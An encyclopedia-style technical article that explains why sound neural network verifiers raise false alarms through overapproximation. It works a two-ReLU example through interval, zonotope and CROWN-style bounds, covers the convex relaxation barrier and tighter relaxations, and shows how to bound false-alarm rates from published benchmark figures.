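# False alarms from overapproximation in safety checking of neural networks

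## What a false alarm is in neural network verification

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove that a trained neural network meets a requirement on every input in a specified set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover it. A verification tool, or checker, instead calculates with whole ranges of values at once. Most checkers use ranges somewhat wider than the true ones to reduce computation. These wider ranges can cause a false alarm, in which the checker flags a possible violation of the requirement even though no input in the set makes the real network violate it.

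### Networks and properties

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Much verification research concentrates on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU node is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Without the bend in this function at zero, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula, which computers can handle quickly.

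A safety property has a pre-condition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a post-condition, which the output must satisfy for every permitted input. The outputs that violate the post-condition make up the forbidden region.

Well-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked a prototype that replaces a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks of 300 ReLU nodes each. Each network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The property φ3 covers a head-on approach. Its pre-condition is that the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the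 unmanned aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. Its post-condition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

The property usually checked for image classifiers is local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining classifications, gives an example with an image of a handwritten 7 and δ = 0.05. Each pixel may change by up to 0.05, independently of the others, and the score for "7" must stay above the score for every other digit.

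### What an overapproximation can settle

An overapproximation is a computed set that contains every value the network can produce, and possibly others. Suppose a property requires a network's single output to stay at or below 10, and the true outputs run from 2 to 8. A checker that computes the range 0 to 9 has proved the property, because the range contains every real output and nothing in it exceeds 10. A less precise checker might compute 0 to 12. That range also contains every real output, but it includes values above 10 that the network never produces. The same range would also be a correct overapproximation for another network whose outputs reach 11 and therefore violate the property, so the range alone doesn't show whether a violation is real.

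Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Let N be the network, Φ the pre-condition, and f a function of the output that is positive exactly when the post-condition holds. The checker builds a set Ω that contains N(x) for every x satisfying Φ, and computes p̂, the minimum of f over Ω. If p̂ is positive, f is positive on every real output, so the property holds. If p̂ is negative, the minimum may be at a point in Ω that no input satisfying Φ produces, so the result doesn't show whether the real network violates the property.

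A checker that ends with a negative p̂ often returns an input as evidence. When the real network behaves correctly on that input, the evidence is a spurious counterexample. A concrete counterexample is a permitted input on which the real network, when run, violates the property. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, give a small case. They overapproximate a network by a smaller one whose output is never below the original's. At the input (1, 1) the original outputs 5 and the smaller network outputs 15. With a limit of 10, say, a checker working on the smaller network would report (1, 1) as a violation, and a single run of the original would show the report to be spurious. (A concrete counterexample that a domain expert would excuse is a different matter, because there the network really does break the property as written.)

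A checker is sound if it never declares a property proved when some permitted input violates it. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a concrete counterexample. Overapproximation keeps a checker sound however loose the approximation is. Even a checker that always answered "the output could be anything" would be sound, though useless. But a loose overapproximation makes the checker incomplete, and it raises false alarms as a result.

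Soundness here is a property of the method, and software that implements the method may not be sound. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, in how a popular checker handled either-or output conditions. The bug led the checker to report false properties as proved. Katz and colleagues likewise warned that, because of rounding errors, their program's soundness was not guaranteed.

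### The possible verdicts

The annual competition for verification tools has more or less standardised the list of verdicts. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns ten points for a correct proof that the property holds or a correct verdict of "violated", loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". Most of the right answers aren't known in advance, so when tools disagree, a claimed violation counts only if the tool supplies an input that really breaks the property. Many papers write "holds" as UNSAT and "violated" as SAT, which can mislead newcomers. The terms describe the result of searching for a violating input, so UNSAT means that no such input exists.

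A false alarm has no line of its own in this list, and where it ends up depends on the kind of tool.

A purely approximate checker makes a fixed number of passes over the network and answers "verified" or "not verified". "Not verified" can mean either a real violation or a false alarm. If the checker also supplies a candidate input, someone can run the network on it to see whether the violation is real. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds this step into the tool, which returns "violated" only after the real network violates the property on the candidate. A spurious candidate does not prove the network safe, though, because some other input may still violate the property.

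A complete tool deals with false alarms internally. The common design is branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each case separately. Zhang and colleagues trace one small run. The first overapproximation gives p̂ = −2.1 with a spurious counterexample, so the tool splits the problem in two. Both halves also raise false alarms, so the tool splits each of them again. It proves two of the four resulting cases, gets another false alarm on the third, and finds a concrete counterexample on the fourth, which ends the run. The user sees only the correct verdict, "violated", and none of the four false alarms.

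Ruling out false alarms takes time, and every real run has a time limit. If false alarms keep coming until the limit, the user sees a timeout. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the top-ranked tool of 2026, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks, about 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. The checks covered six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and on one of them 14.33% of checks timed out. Presumably some of the properties that timed out hold and others fail, but the user can't tell which from a timeout. Tighter limits are common. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and counts a query that runs over as "unknown". In its main experiments, that happened to 1% to 5% of queries, depending on the dataset.

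Many tools combine the two designs. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reproduce the description of one called NNV. It first runs simulations to look for a counterexample. If that fails, it tries a coarse overapproximation, then a tighter one, then exact analysis where the network allows it, until it has a proof or runs out of time. An "unknown" from a tool like this may reflect a false alarm at any of several stages, so it helps to check which stage the run reached.

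### One error, two names

Papers use different terms for a false alarm. Some treat the checker as a bug finder, so a warning is the positive result and a false alarm is a false positive. Others treat "robust" as the positive result, which makes the same event a false negative.

Maleki and Adibi (2026) explain the second convention in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Let l* be the largest margin by which a wrong class can outscore the right one anywhere within the radius, and let L be the checker's upper bound on l*. The checker certifies the input when L is below zero for every wrong class. A false negative is an input that is robust but not certified, with l* < 0 but L ≥ 0. A false positive would need l* ≥ 0 and L < 0, which is impossible because L is never smaller than l*. In one of their examples, the image shows an 8 and the wrong class is 2. A loose relaxation gives L = 0.0355 and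 fails to certify the image, while a tighter relaxation gives L = −0.1793 and succeeds.

| The network at this input | The checker's answer | If "robust" is the positive result | If "violation" is the positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Certified | True positive | True negative |
| Robust | Not certified (false alarm) | False negative | False positive |
| Not robust | Not certified | True negative | True positive |
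| Not robust | Certified (impossible if sound) | False positive | False negative |

*FAME* describes soundness as "No False Positives" and completeness as "No False Negatives", but under the bug finder's convention the two descriptions would be swapped. So a paper that claims zero false positives may mean only that its checker is sound, and a sound checker can still raise any number of false alarms.

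Maleki and Adibi also sometimes write that a loose checker identifies a robust input as non-robust. The calculation does not justify that claim, as they recognise elsewhere, because a bound at or above zero can come from a real weakness or from a loose relaxation. "Not certified" is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues use the term "false alarm", which has the advantage of not depending on which result counts as positive. It also distinguishes the error from false positives in language-model tests, which involve no overapproximation.

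### Why checkers do not simply compute the exact answer

Exact checking methods exist and never report false alarms, but they can be slow. Each ReLU node is either active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. Within one pattern the network is linear, so it can be checked quickly by linear programming, a standard technique for linear constraints. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰.

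Cleverer search avoids most of them in practice, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that an algorithm guaranteed to solve it quickly would also quickly solve a very large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. They translated one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms and is satisfied if at least one is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these values can reach the total number of clauses only if the formula has a solution.

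Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found gaps in the proof. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component that was supposed to force them close to 0 or 1 let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced that component with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at exactly 0 and 1. The original proof also relied on checking a violating input quickly, without showing that such an input can always be written down compactly. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of active and inactive nodes instead. This implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed bound, so the hardness comes from the ReLUs. The problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022),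 extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

The translation from 3-SAT is also used to test checkers. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of 100 random formulas translated into ReLU networks, half with a solution and half without. Because the correct answers are known in advance, a checker that gets one wrong has a bug.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and actual networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved φ3 for all 42 networks they tried in just under eight hours of total computing time. Their search never needed more than 69 nested case splits on any of the ten properties, although the networks have 300 nodes. But it timed out on four of the 45 networks for φ1 and on the only network they tested for φ7.

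Approximate checking takes far less computation than complete checking, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states this contrast as a theorem. A checker based on relaxation, which replaces each exact ReLU constraint with a looser one, runs in time proportional to the number of weights for a fixed number of passes, and stays sound however loose the relaxation is. Any complete checker must, in the worst case, take time exponential in the number of ReLUs whose state the bounds leave open. The claim about complete checkers depends on an unproved assumption, since an unconditional proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Tool builders still act on the claim. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds that are quick to compute on a GPU, so even the strongest current tool uses much of its computation on overapproximations that may raise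 false alarms.

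## How a sound approximation reports a violation that cannot happen

A network with only two ReLUs can produce a false alarm, and it is small enough to check by hand. It takes one number x between −1 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The property is that y never exceeds 0.6. When x is below 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. From 0 to 0.5, only the first is active, so y equals x. Above 0.5, both are active and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which falls to 0 at x = 1. The largest output is 0.5, so the property holds, but several standard sound methods fail to prove it.

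### Three bounds for one small network

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in turn. The first ReLU receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on y combines the highest first output with the lowest second output, which gives 1 − 2·0 = 1. The checker raises an alarm because this bound is above 0.6. But the first output is 1 only at x = 1, and the second is 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so no input produces both values.

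A more careful method bounds each ReLU by straight lines and keeps x in the formula. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line ½(x + 1), which joins its two end points. The second ReLU enters y with a minus sign, so an upper bound on y needs a lower bound on that ReLU. Any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Together they give

y ≤ ½(x + 1) − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

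With the usual default here, α = 0, the bound is 0.5x + 0.5. It reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound.

Other slopes can give a lower bound. For a given α, the highest value of the bound over all permitted x is |0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α, which equals 1 − α for slopes up to 0.25 and 3α for steeper ones. The best choice is therefore α = 0.25, where x drops out of the formula and the bound is 0.75. A slope of 1 would give 3, much worse than intervals. Even the best bound is above 0.6, so the alarm remains.

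A linear-programming solver that uses every available line for both ReLUs at once also arrives at 0.75. It returns x = 0.5 as the violating input, with the first ReLU at 0.75 and the second at 0. The real network outputs 0.5 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The optimised bound is low enough to verify a limit of 0.8, but it raises a false alarm for any limit that is at least 0.5 and below 0.75.

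### Where the surplus comes from

Interval arithmetic fails on this network because it does not track that both ReLUs receive the same x. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), which describes a checker developed at the French research organisation CEA, gives a minimal example. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. Neurons in a layer usually share many inputs, so this error can occur in many places.

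A false alarm can arise even after the last layer. Suppose the property is that score y₀ never exceeds score y₁, and the checker has computed y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁, where ε₀ and ε₁ are unknowns between −1 and 1. Taken separately, y₀ ranges from −7 to 3 and y₁ from −3 to 3. These ranges overlap, so comparing them cannot prove the property. Subtracting the expressions first gives y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2, which is never positive, so the property holds. PyRAT adds a layer to the network to do this subtraction.

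The description of the permitted inputs can also lose a quantity that the inputs share. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) checked networks that rebuild images from radio signals. In its model, fading rotates every received symbol by the same unknown angle. The ordinary interval encoding gives each coordinate its own range, so it allows a different angle for each symbol. Encoding the single rotation instead, with an angle uncertain by up to 10 degrees, raised the number of cases that the checker proved safe from 19 to 192.

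Keeping track of x does not remove the surplus altogether, as the bound of 0.75 shows. The rest comes from ReLUs whose sign the checker can't settle. Let z be the input to a ReLU and h its output, and suppose the checker knows that l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least 0, then h = z. If u is at most 0, then h = 0. The checker loses nothing in either case. But if l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable: its graph bends within the range, and no single linear formula describes it. Linear programming needs a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The smallest convex region around the bent graph is a triangle:

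h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The surplus is greatest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows outputs up to −lu/(u − l). For the first ReLU of the example, with l = −1 and u = 1, this maximum surplus is 0.5. At x = 0.5, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 while the true output is 0.5, and this difference accounts for all of the excess in the best bound.

Fast methods need one line above the graph and one below it. The top of the triangle is already a single line, but the bottom is made of two, so these methods use h ≥ αz instead, with some α between 0 and 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule used by DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods. They set α = 0 if |l| ≥ |u| and α = 1 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines. For the second ReLU of the example, l = −1.5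 and u = 0.5. A slope of 0 leaves an area of 0.5 and a slope of 1 leaves 1.5, so the rule gives 0. It misses 0.25 because it depends only on l and u, whereas the best slope also depends on the property and on the other ReLU.

### From intervals to optimised slopes

Interval bound propagation applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. It computes the upper bound of a weighted sum by multiplying positive weights by the upper ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights by the lower ends. The whole method takes roughly as much computation as two runs of the network.

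Zonotopes keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, so linear layers add no surplus. For an unstable ReLU, the method puts a second line under the graph, parallel to the top of the triangle, and covers the strip between them with a new noise symbol. If λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(u − l), the output becomes λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)ε. With x = ε₁, the example works out as follows:

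- ReLU(x) becomes 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂
- ReLU(x − 0.5) becomes 0.25ε₁ + 0.0625 + 0.1875ε₃
- y becomes 0.125 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.375ε₃

The symbol for the input cancels, and the largest possible y is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.75. Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, which slows the calculation on large networks. PyRAT can merge symbols to save time, but this loses some precision.

DeepPoly and CROWN work backwards from the output, using back-substitution. To find an upper bound, the checker starts with the formula for the output. It replaces each ReLU with the line above its graph if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, or the line below if the coefficient is negative. It then replaces each ReLU's input with the weighted sum that produces it, and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear bound A·x + b. If each input may differ from x₀ by at most δ, the bound's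 highest value is A·x₀ + δ‖A‖₁ + b, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The expression |0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α from the example is this formula with x₀ = 0 and δ = 1.

The lines depend on l and u, so the checker must first bound the input of every earlier ReLU in the same way. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

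α-CROWN adds a search for better slopes. It treats every α as an adjustable number, computes the bound, and uses gradient descent to move the slopes in the direction that tightens it, keeping each between 0 and 1. Any slopes in that range give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. Each step costs another full round of back-substitution.

| Method | What it stores for each neuron | Cost | Upper bound on y in the example |
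|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers | About two runs of the network | 1 |
| Zonotopes | A centre and a weight for each noise symbol | Grows with the number of unstable ReLUs | 0.75 |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | One line above and one below | One round of back-substitution | 1 |
| α-CROWN | The same, with adjustable lower slopes | One round for each optimisation step | 0.75 |

Le and colleagues describe intervals as the fastest and loosest of these and α-CROWN as slower but tighter than DeepPoly. This order doesn't hold for every network. DeepPoly and CROWN usually give tighter bounds than zonotopes, but zonotopes are tighter in the example because their fixed lower slope for the second ReLU happens to be 0.25. Zonotopes can also include negative ReLU outputs, which even intervals exclude. By default, PyRAT runs intervals alongside its other methods and uses them to tighten the results.

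### How the surplus grows from layer to layer

The bounds from one layer supply l and u for the next, so a loose bound early on makes every later triangle larger. If the checker had only the range −2 to 2 for the input of the first ReLU in the example, instead of −1 to 1, the upper line would become ½(x + 2). The best bound on y would rise from 0.75 to 1.25, even though the network and its permitted inputs were the same. Wider ranges also straddle zero more often, so the checker must treat more ReLUs as unstable.

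With intervals, the overapproximation can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, studied networks whose layers only rotate or reflect their input in n dimensions, with no ReLUs. A rotated cube no longer lines up with the axes, so interval arithmetic wraps it in a larger axis-aligned box, then rotates that box and wraps it again. For a random rotation, each wrapping multiplies the width by about √(2n/π). Several rotations amount to a single rotation, so the true range grows by that factor only once. With 100 dimensions and five layers, the true range grows about 8-fold and the computed one about 32,000-fold. Specialists in differential equations have long known this as the wrapping effect. Zonotopes avoid it in linear layers because they can represent the rotated cube exactly.

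Interval bounds get looser with width as well as depth. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the size of the true output range of a two-layer linear network with random weights to the size that intervals compute. The ratio of the true size to the computed size falls in proportion to one over the square root of the middle layer's width. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, so the computed interval is about 18 times as wide as the true range. Trained networks can behave quite differently, particularly if the training aimed at tight bounds, but the calculations suggest why plain intervals are often useless on networks trained without verification in mind.

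### Geometric and functional loss

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the looseness of bound propagation into two parts. At each layer, the checker encloses the true set of ReLU inputs in a simpler, larger set. The looseness caused by this enlargement is called geometric loss. The checker then looks for a linear bound that holds throughout the larger set. If the bound is weaker than it needs to be even for that set, the added looseness is called functional loss.

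In the example, the two ReLUs receive x and x − 0.5, and the pairs of values that can occur form a line segment. α-CROWN encloses the segment in a square with sides of length 2. The square contains pairs such as 1 and −1, for which y would be 1, and the linear bound has to hold for them too. If the bound had to hold only on the segment, the flat bound y ≤ 0.5 would be valid and prove the property. All of α-CROWN's surplus is therefore geometric. Chiu and colleagues show that α-CROWN has no functional loss over any box, because its best linear bound has exactly the same extreme value as the ReLU expression it replaces.

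Geometric loss is severe when the permitted change to an input is limited in Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The permitted inputs then form an n-dimensional ball, and the smallest upright box around it has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072 and the corners are about 55 times as far away. α-CROWN uses the ball when it evaluates its final formula, but it draws its lines over boxes around the ReLU inputs of each layer, where similar enlargement can occur. The local robustness property defined in the previous section lets each pixel vary independently, so its permitted inputs already form a box and nothing is lost at the input.

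A smaller set does not help much if it doesn't lead to a tighter linear bound. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) describes a method that intersects the box with an ellipsoid, and for a ball centred at zero it tightens the linear bound by a factor of up to √n. But the method takes its slopes from α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues show that when the ellipsoid is not centred at zero, those slopes can prevent the ellipsoid from tightening the bound, which is a functional loss. Their own method removes the restriction on the slopes.

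### The convex relaxation barrier

Intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly and α-CROWN all relax one ReLU at a time, and no method that does so can give a tighter bound than the full triangle. This is why the linear-programming solver and α-CROWN both stopped at 0.75 in the example. Salman and colleagues set up a general framework for checkers that replace each activation function separately with a convex constraint, and proved that none of them can give a tighter bound than the tightest such constraints allow. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to checkers that solve the dual problem, which means that they search for the best provable bound instead of the worst point.

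Even a network that computes the larger of two numbers can cause a false alarm. A network can compute max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + b. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of ½(a − b + 1) + b = ½(a + b + 1), which reaches 1.5, though the true maximum is 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, so writing the network differently would not fix this completely.

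In 2019, it still seemed possible that the barrier made little difference in practice. Most fast checkers were looser than the triangle, so solving the triangle problem exactly might have eliminated most of their false alarms. Salman and colleagues tested this on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They solved linear programs for the upper and lower bounds of every hidden neuron and then for the final scores, which took more than 22 CPU-years in total. The networks classified CIFAR-10 images or MNIST handwritten digits. Some were trained normally, and others were trained to be robust.

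One study took ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the largest radius that the triangle relaxation could certify with the radius at which an attack succeeded. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. On MNIST networks trained ordinarily or on attacked images, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly improved only slightly on a fast approximate method.

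The true radius lies between the two figures, but the attack may have missed violations closer to the image, so the gap alone doesn't show how much of it the relaxation causes. Another of their experiments included an exact solver with a limit of one hour per problem. For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, the solver established that at most 5.78% of test images were misclassified or open to attack. The triangle relaxation failed to certify 10.04%, so at least 4.26% of test images were false alarms under the best relaxation of this kind.

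### Relaxations that pass the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation function separately, and later work has overcome it in several ways.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still treat one neuron at a time, but they include the inputs to its weighted sum. Take ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle depends only on the sum, which runs from −2 to 2, and when the sum is 0 it allows an output of up to 1. But x₂ is at most 1, so the output can't exceed x₁ + 1. Likewise, it can't exceed x₂ + 1, so at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the output must be 0, its true value. A neuron with many inputs may have exponentially many such inequalities, but they found a way to find the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast version certified more images than the full triangle relaxation on six of seven networks, and usually took much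 less time. The new inequalities would not help with the example at the start of this section, because each ReLU there has only one input, and in that case they reduce to the triangle.

Removing this false alarm requires a multi-neuron relaxation, which puts joint constraints on several ReLUs. As x runs from −1 to 1, the true values of x and the two ReLU outputs trace a path of three straight pieces in three-dimensional space. The smallest convex region containing the path is a solid whose corners are the path's end points and bends, at x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. A linear expression such as y reaches its maximum over this solid at a corner, and at the four corners y is 0, 0, 0.5 and 0. The upper bound is therefore 0.5, and the alarm disappears. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves the related general result that, for every piecewise linear function of one input,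 there is a network with a single layer of ReLUs that multi-neuron relaxations analyse exactly.

Finding joint constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them only for a small selection of neurons and uses ordinary lines for the rest. It chooses the neurons with the rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split, since those rules already pick out ReLUs with troublesome relaxations. On robustness checks of MNIST networks, adding this method to the verification tool Marabou let it solve 49% more queries, with 17% less running time.

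Semidefinite relaxations start from an exact description of the ReLU. Its input is written as z = p − q, where p and q are both at least 0 and pq = 0, so its output is p. The product pq makes this description difficult to handle. The relaxation therefore replaces such products, for all pairs of neurons, with the entries of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies. This matrix keeps information about how neurons vary together, which a separate triangle for each ReLU would lose.

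The standard version omits the fact that products of non-negative numbers are non-negative. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) include it in *(DNN)²*, and in tests involving 100 ReLU networks, their bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. The matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons and quickly becomes unmanageable, so they represent it by a much thinner one. This makes the calculation far faster, but the solver may then stop at a solution that is only locally the best, and the value there may not be a valid bound. They therefore search for a separate certificate that the solution is the best overall, which the method needs to be sound.

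Chiu and colleagues estimate that full semidefinite methods remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN and their newer method use formulas from the semidefinite approach inside ordinary bound propagation, which scales to much larger networks. The gain for Euclidean perturbations is large. On one MNIST network trained on attacked images, α-CROWN certified none of the test images, SDP-CROWN certified 33%, and the newer method certified 90.5%. Attacks had succeeded on only 1.5% of the images, so many of α-CROWN's failures were false alarms.

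These tighter relaxations have not made convex methods complete. Mao and colleagues proved that even the best possible multi-neuron relaxation, one that captures all the neurons in each layer jointly, still gives loose bounds on some networks. In their example, a first layer produces pairs (u₁, u₂), and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, so any convex region around the first layer's outputs must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces. The true minimum of the output is 1, but the formula gives 0 at (1, 1), and a checker that works layer by layer cannot exclude that point. On other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, and handling any fixed number of layers together does not solve the problem. Mao and colleagues also show that one can obtain exact bounds by rewriting the network with extra ReLUs that leave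 its function unchanged, or by dividing the input region into pieces and bounding each one separately.

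## Measuring how often the alarms are false

When a loose checker fails to prove an input safe, the alarm is false if the input is actually safe. An exact count of false alarms requires the correct answer for every flagged input, and complete tools often time out before finding it. Developers can still bound the share of alarms that are false by running an attack and a sound verifier on the flagged inputs. Any input the verifier proves safe was a false alarm, so the share of these inputs is a lower limit. Any violation the attack finds is real, so the share of inputs without a known violation is an upper limit.

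### Sorting the flagged inputs

For local robustness, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the checker on every test input and set aside the ones it proves safe. The rest are the alarms.
2. Run an attack on each alarm. If it finds a concrete counterexample, the alarm is real. An input that the network already misclassifies also counts as real, because the unchanged input is one of the permitted ones.
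3. Run the strongest available verifier on the alarms that are left. If it proves the property, the alarm was false. If it finds a counterexample that the attack missed, the alarm was real.
4. Record whatever remains as undecided.

Suppose a checker proves 60 of 100 images safe and flags 40. An attack breaks 10 of the 40, a stronger verifier proves 25 safe, and 5 remain undecided. Between 62.5% (25 of 40) and 75% (30 of 40) of the alarms are then false, depending on how many of the undecided ones are.

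The same calculation works with published percentages. Let c be the checker's verified accuracy, s the strongest verifier's, and a the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Then

(s − c)/(1 − c) ≤ false share of alarms ≤ (a − c)/(1 − c)

Maleki and Adibi state that the true share of robust inputs is at least the verified accuracy and at most one minus the attack's success rate. The lower limit holds even if the two verifiers succeed on different inputs, because every input that a verifier proves robust is truly robust.

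Reporting the whole range of possible false-alarm rates is safer than dividing the undecided alarms in the same proportion as the settled ones. Both tools failed on the undecided inputs, so these inputs are probably unlike the others.

### False alarms under Euclidean perturbations

Chiu and colleagues report all the figures needed for this calculation. They tested 14 image classifiers with input changes limited in Euclidean length, and they give the verified accuracy of several verifiers and the upper limit on that accuracy set by a PGD attack. Their own method, combined with branch and bound, matched or beat every other verifier on all 14 networks.

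α-CROWN flagged every image on CNN-small ADV, the MNIST network from the previous section on which it certified nothing. The strongest method proved 96.5% safe, and the attack left a ceiling of 98.5%. Between 96.5% and 98.5% of α-CROWN's alarms were therefore false.

The result is less one-sided on CNN-A-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network. α-CROWN proved 0.5% of the images safe and flagged the other 99.5%. The strongest method proved 49% safe, and the ceiling was 63.5%. Of all the images, 48.5% were false alarms, 36.5% were real failures and 14.5% were undecided. False alarms therefore made up between about 49% and 63% of the images α-CROWN flagged.

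| Network | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Strongest method | Ceiling from attack | False share of α-CROWN's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0% | 2.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 96.5–98.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 3% | 29.5% | 86.5% | 98% | 86–98% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0% | 16.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 5% | 24% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 59–74% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 0.5% | 12.5% | 49% | 63.5% | 49–63% |
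| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 42% | 53% | 42–53% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24.5% | 35.5% | 45.5% | 47% | 28–30% |

The last column is calculated from the other columns, which list the verified accuracies and ceilings that Chiu and colleagues report. The two limits are equal for ConvSmall, so the procedure classified every alarm as either false (84.5%) or real (15.5%). Training limited how sharply the outputs of ConvSmall and CNN-C can respond to a change in the input. The ranges are narrow for all nine networks trained this way, with at most 2% of images undecided, compared with up to 14.5% on the five networks without this training.

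β-CROWN adds branch and bound to the bounds from α-CROWN, and here it had 150 seconds per image. On CNN-small ADV it proved only 2.5% of the images safe and took 147 seconds on average, so nearly every run must have reached the time limit. Between 96% and 98% of the images it left unproved were in fact safe. On CNN-A-Adv it proved 12.5%, and between 42% and 58% of the rest were safe. A developer who waited two and a half minutes per image would still have faced mostly false alarms on the first network and roughly an even mix on the second.

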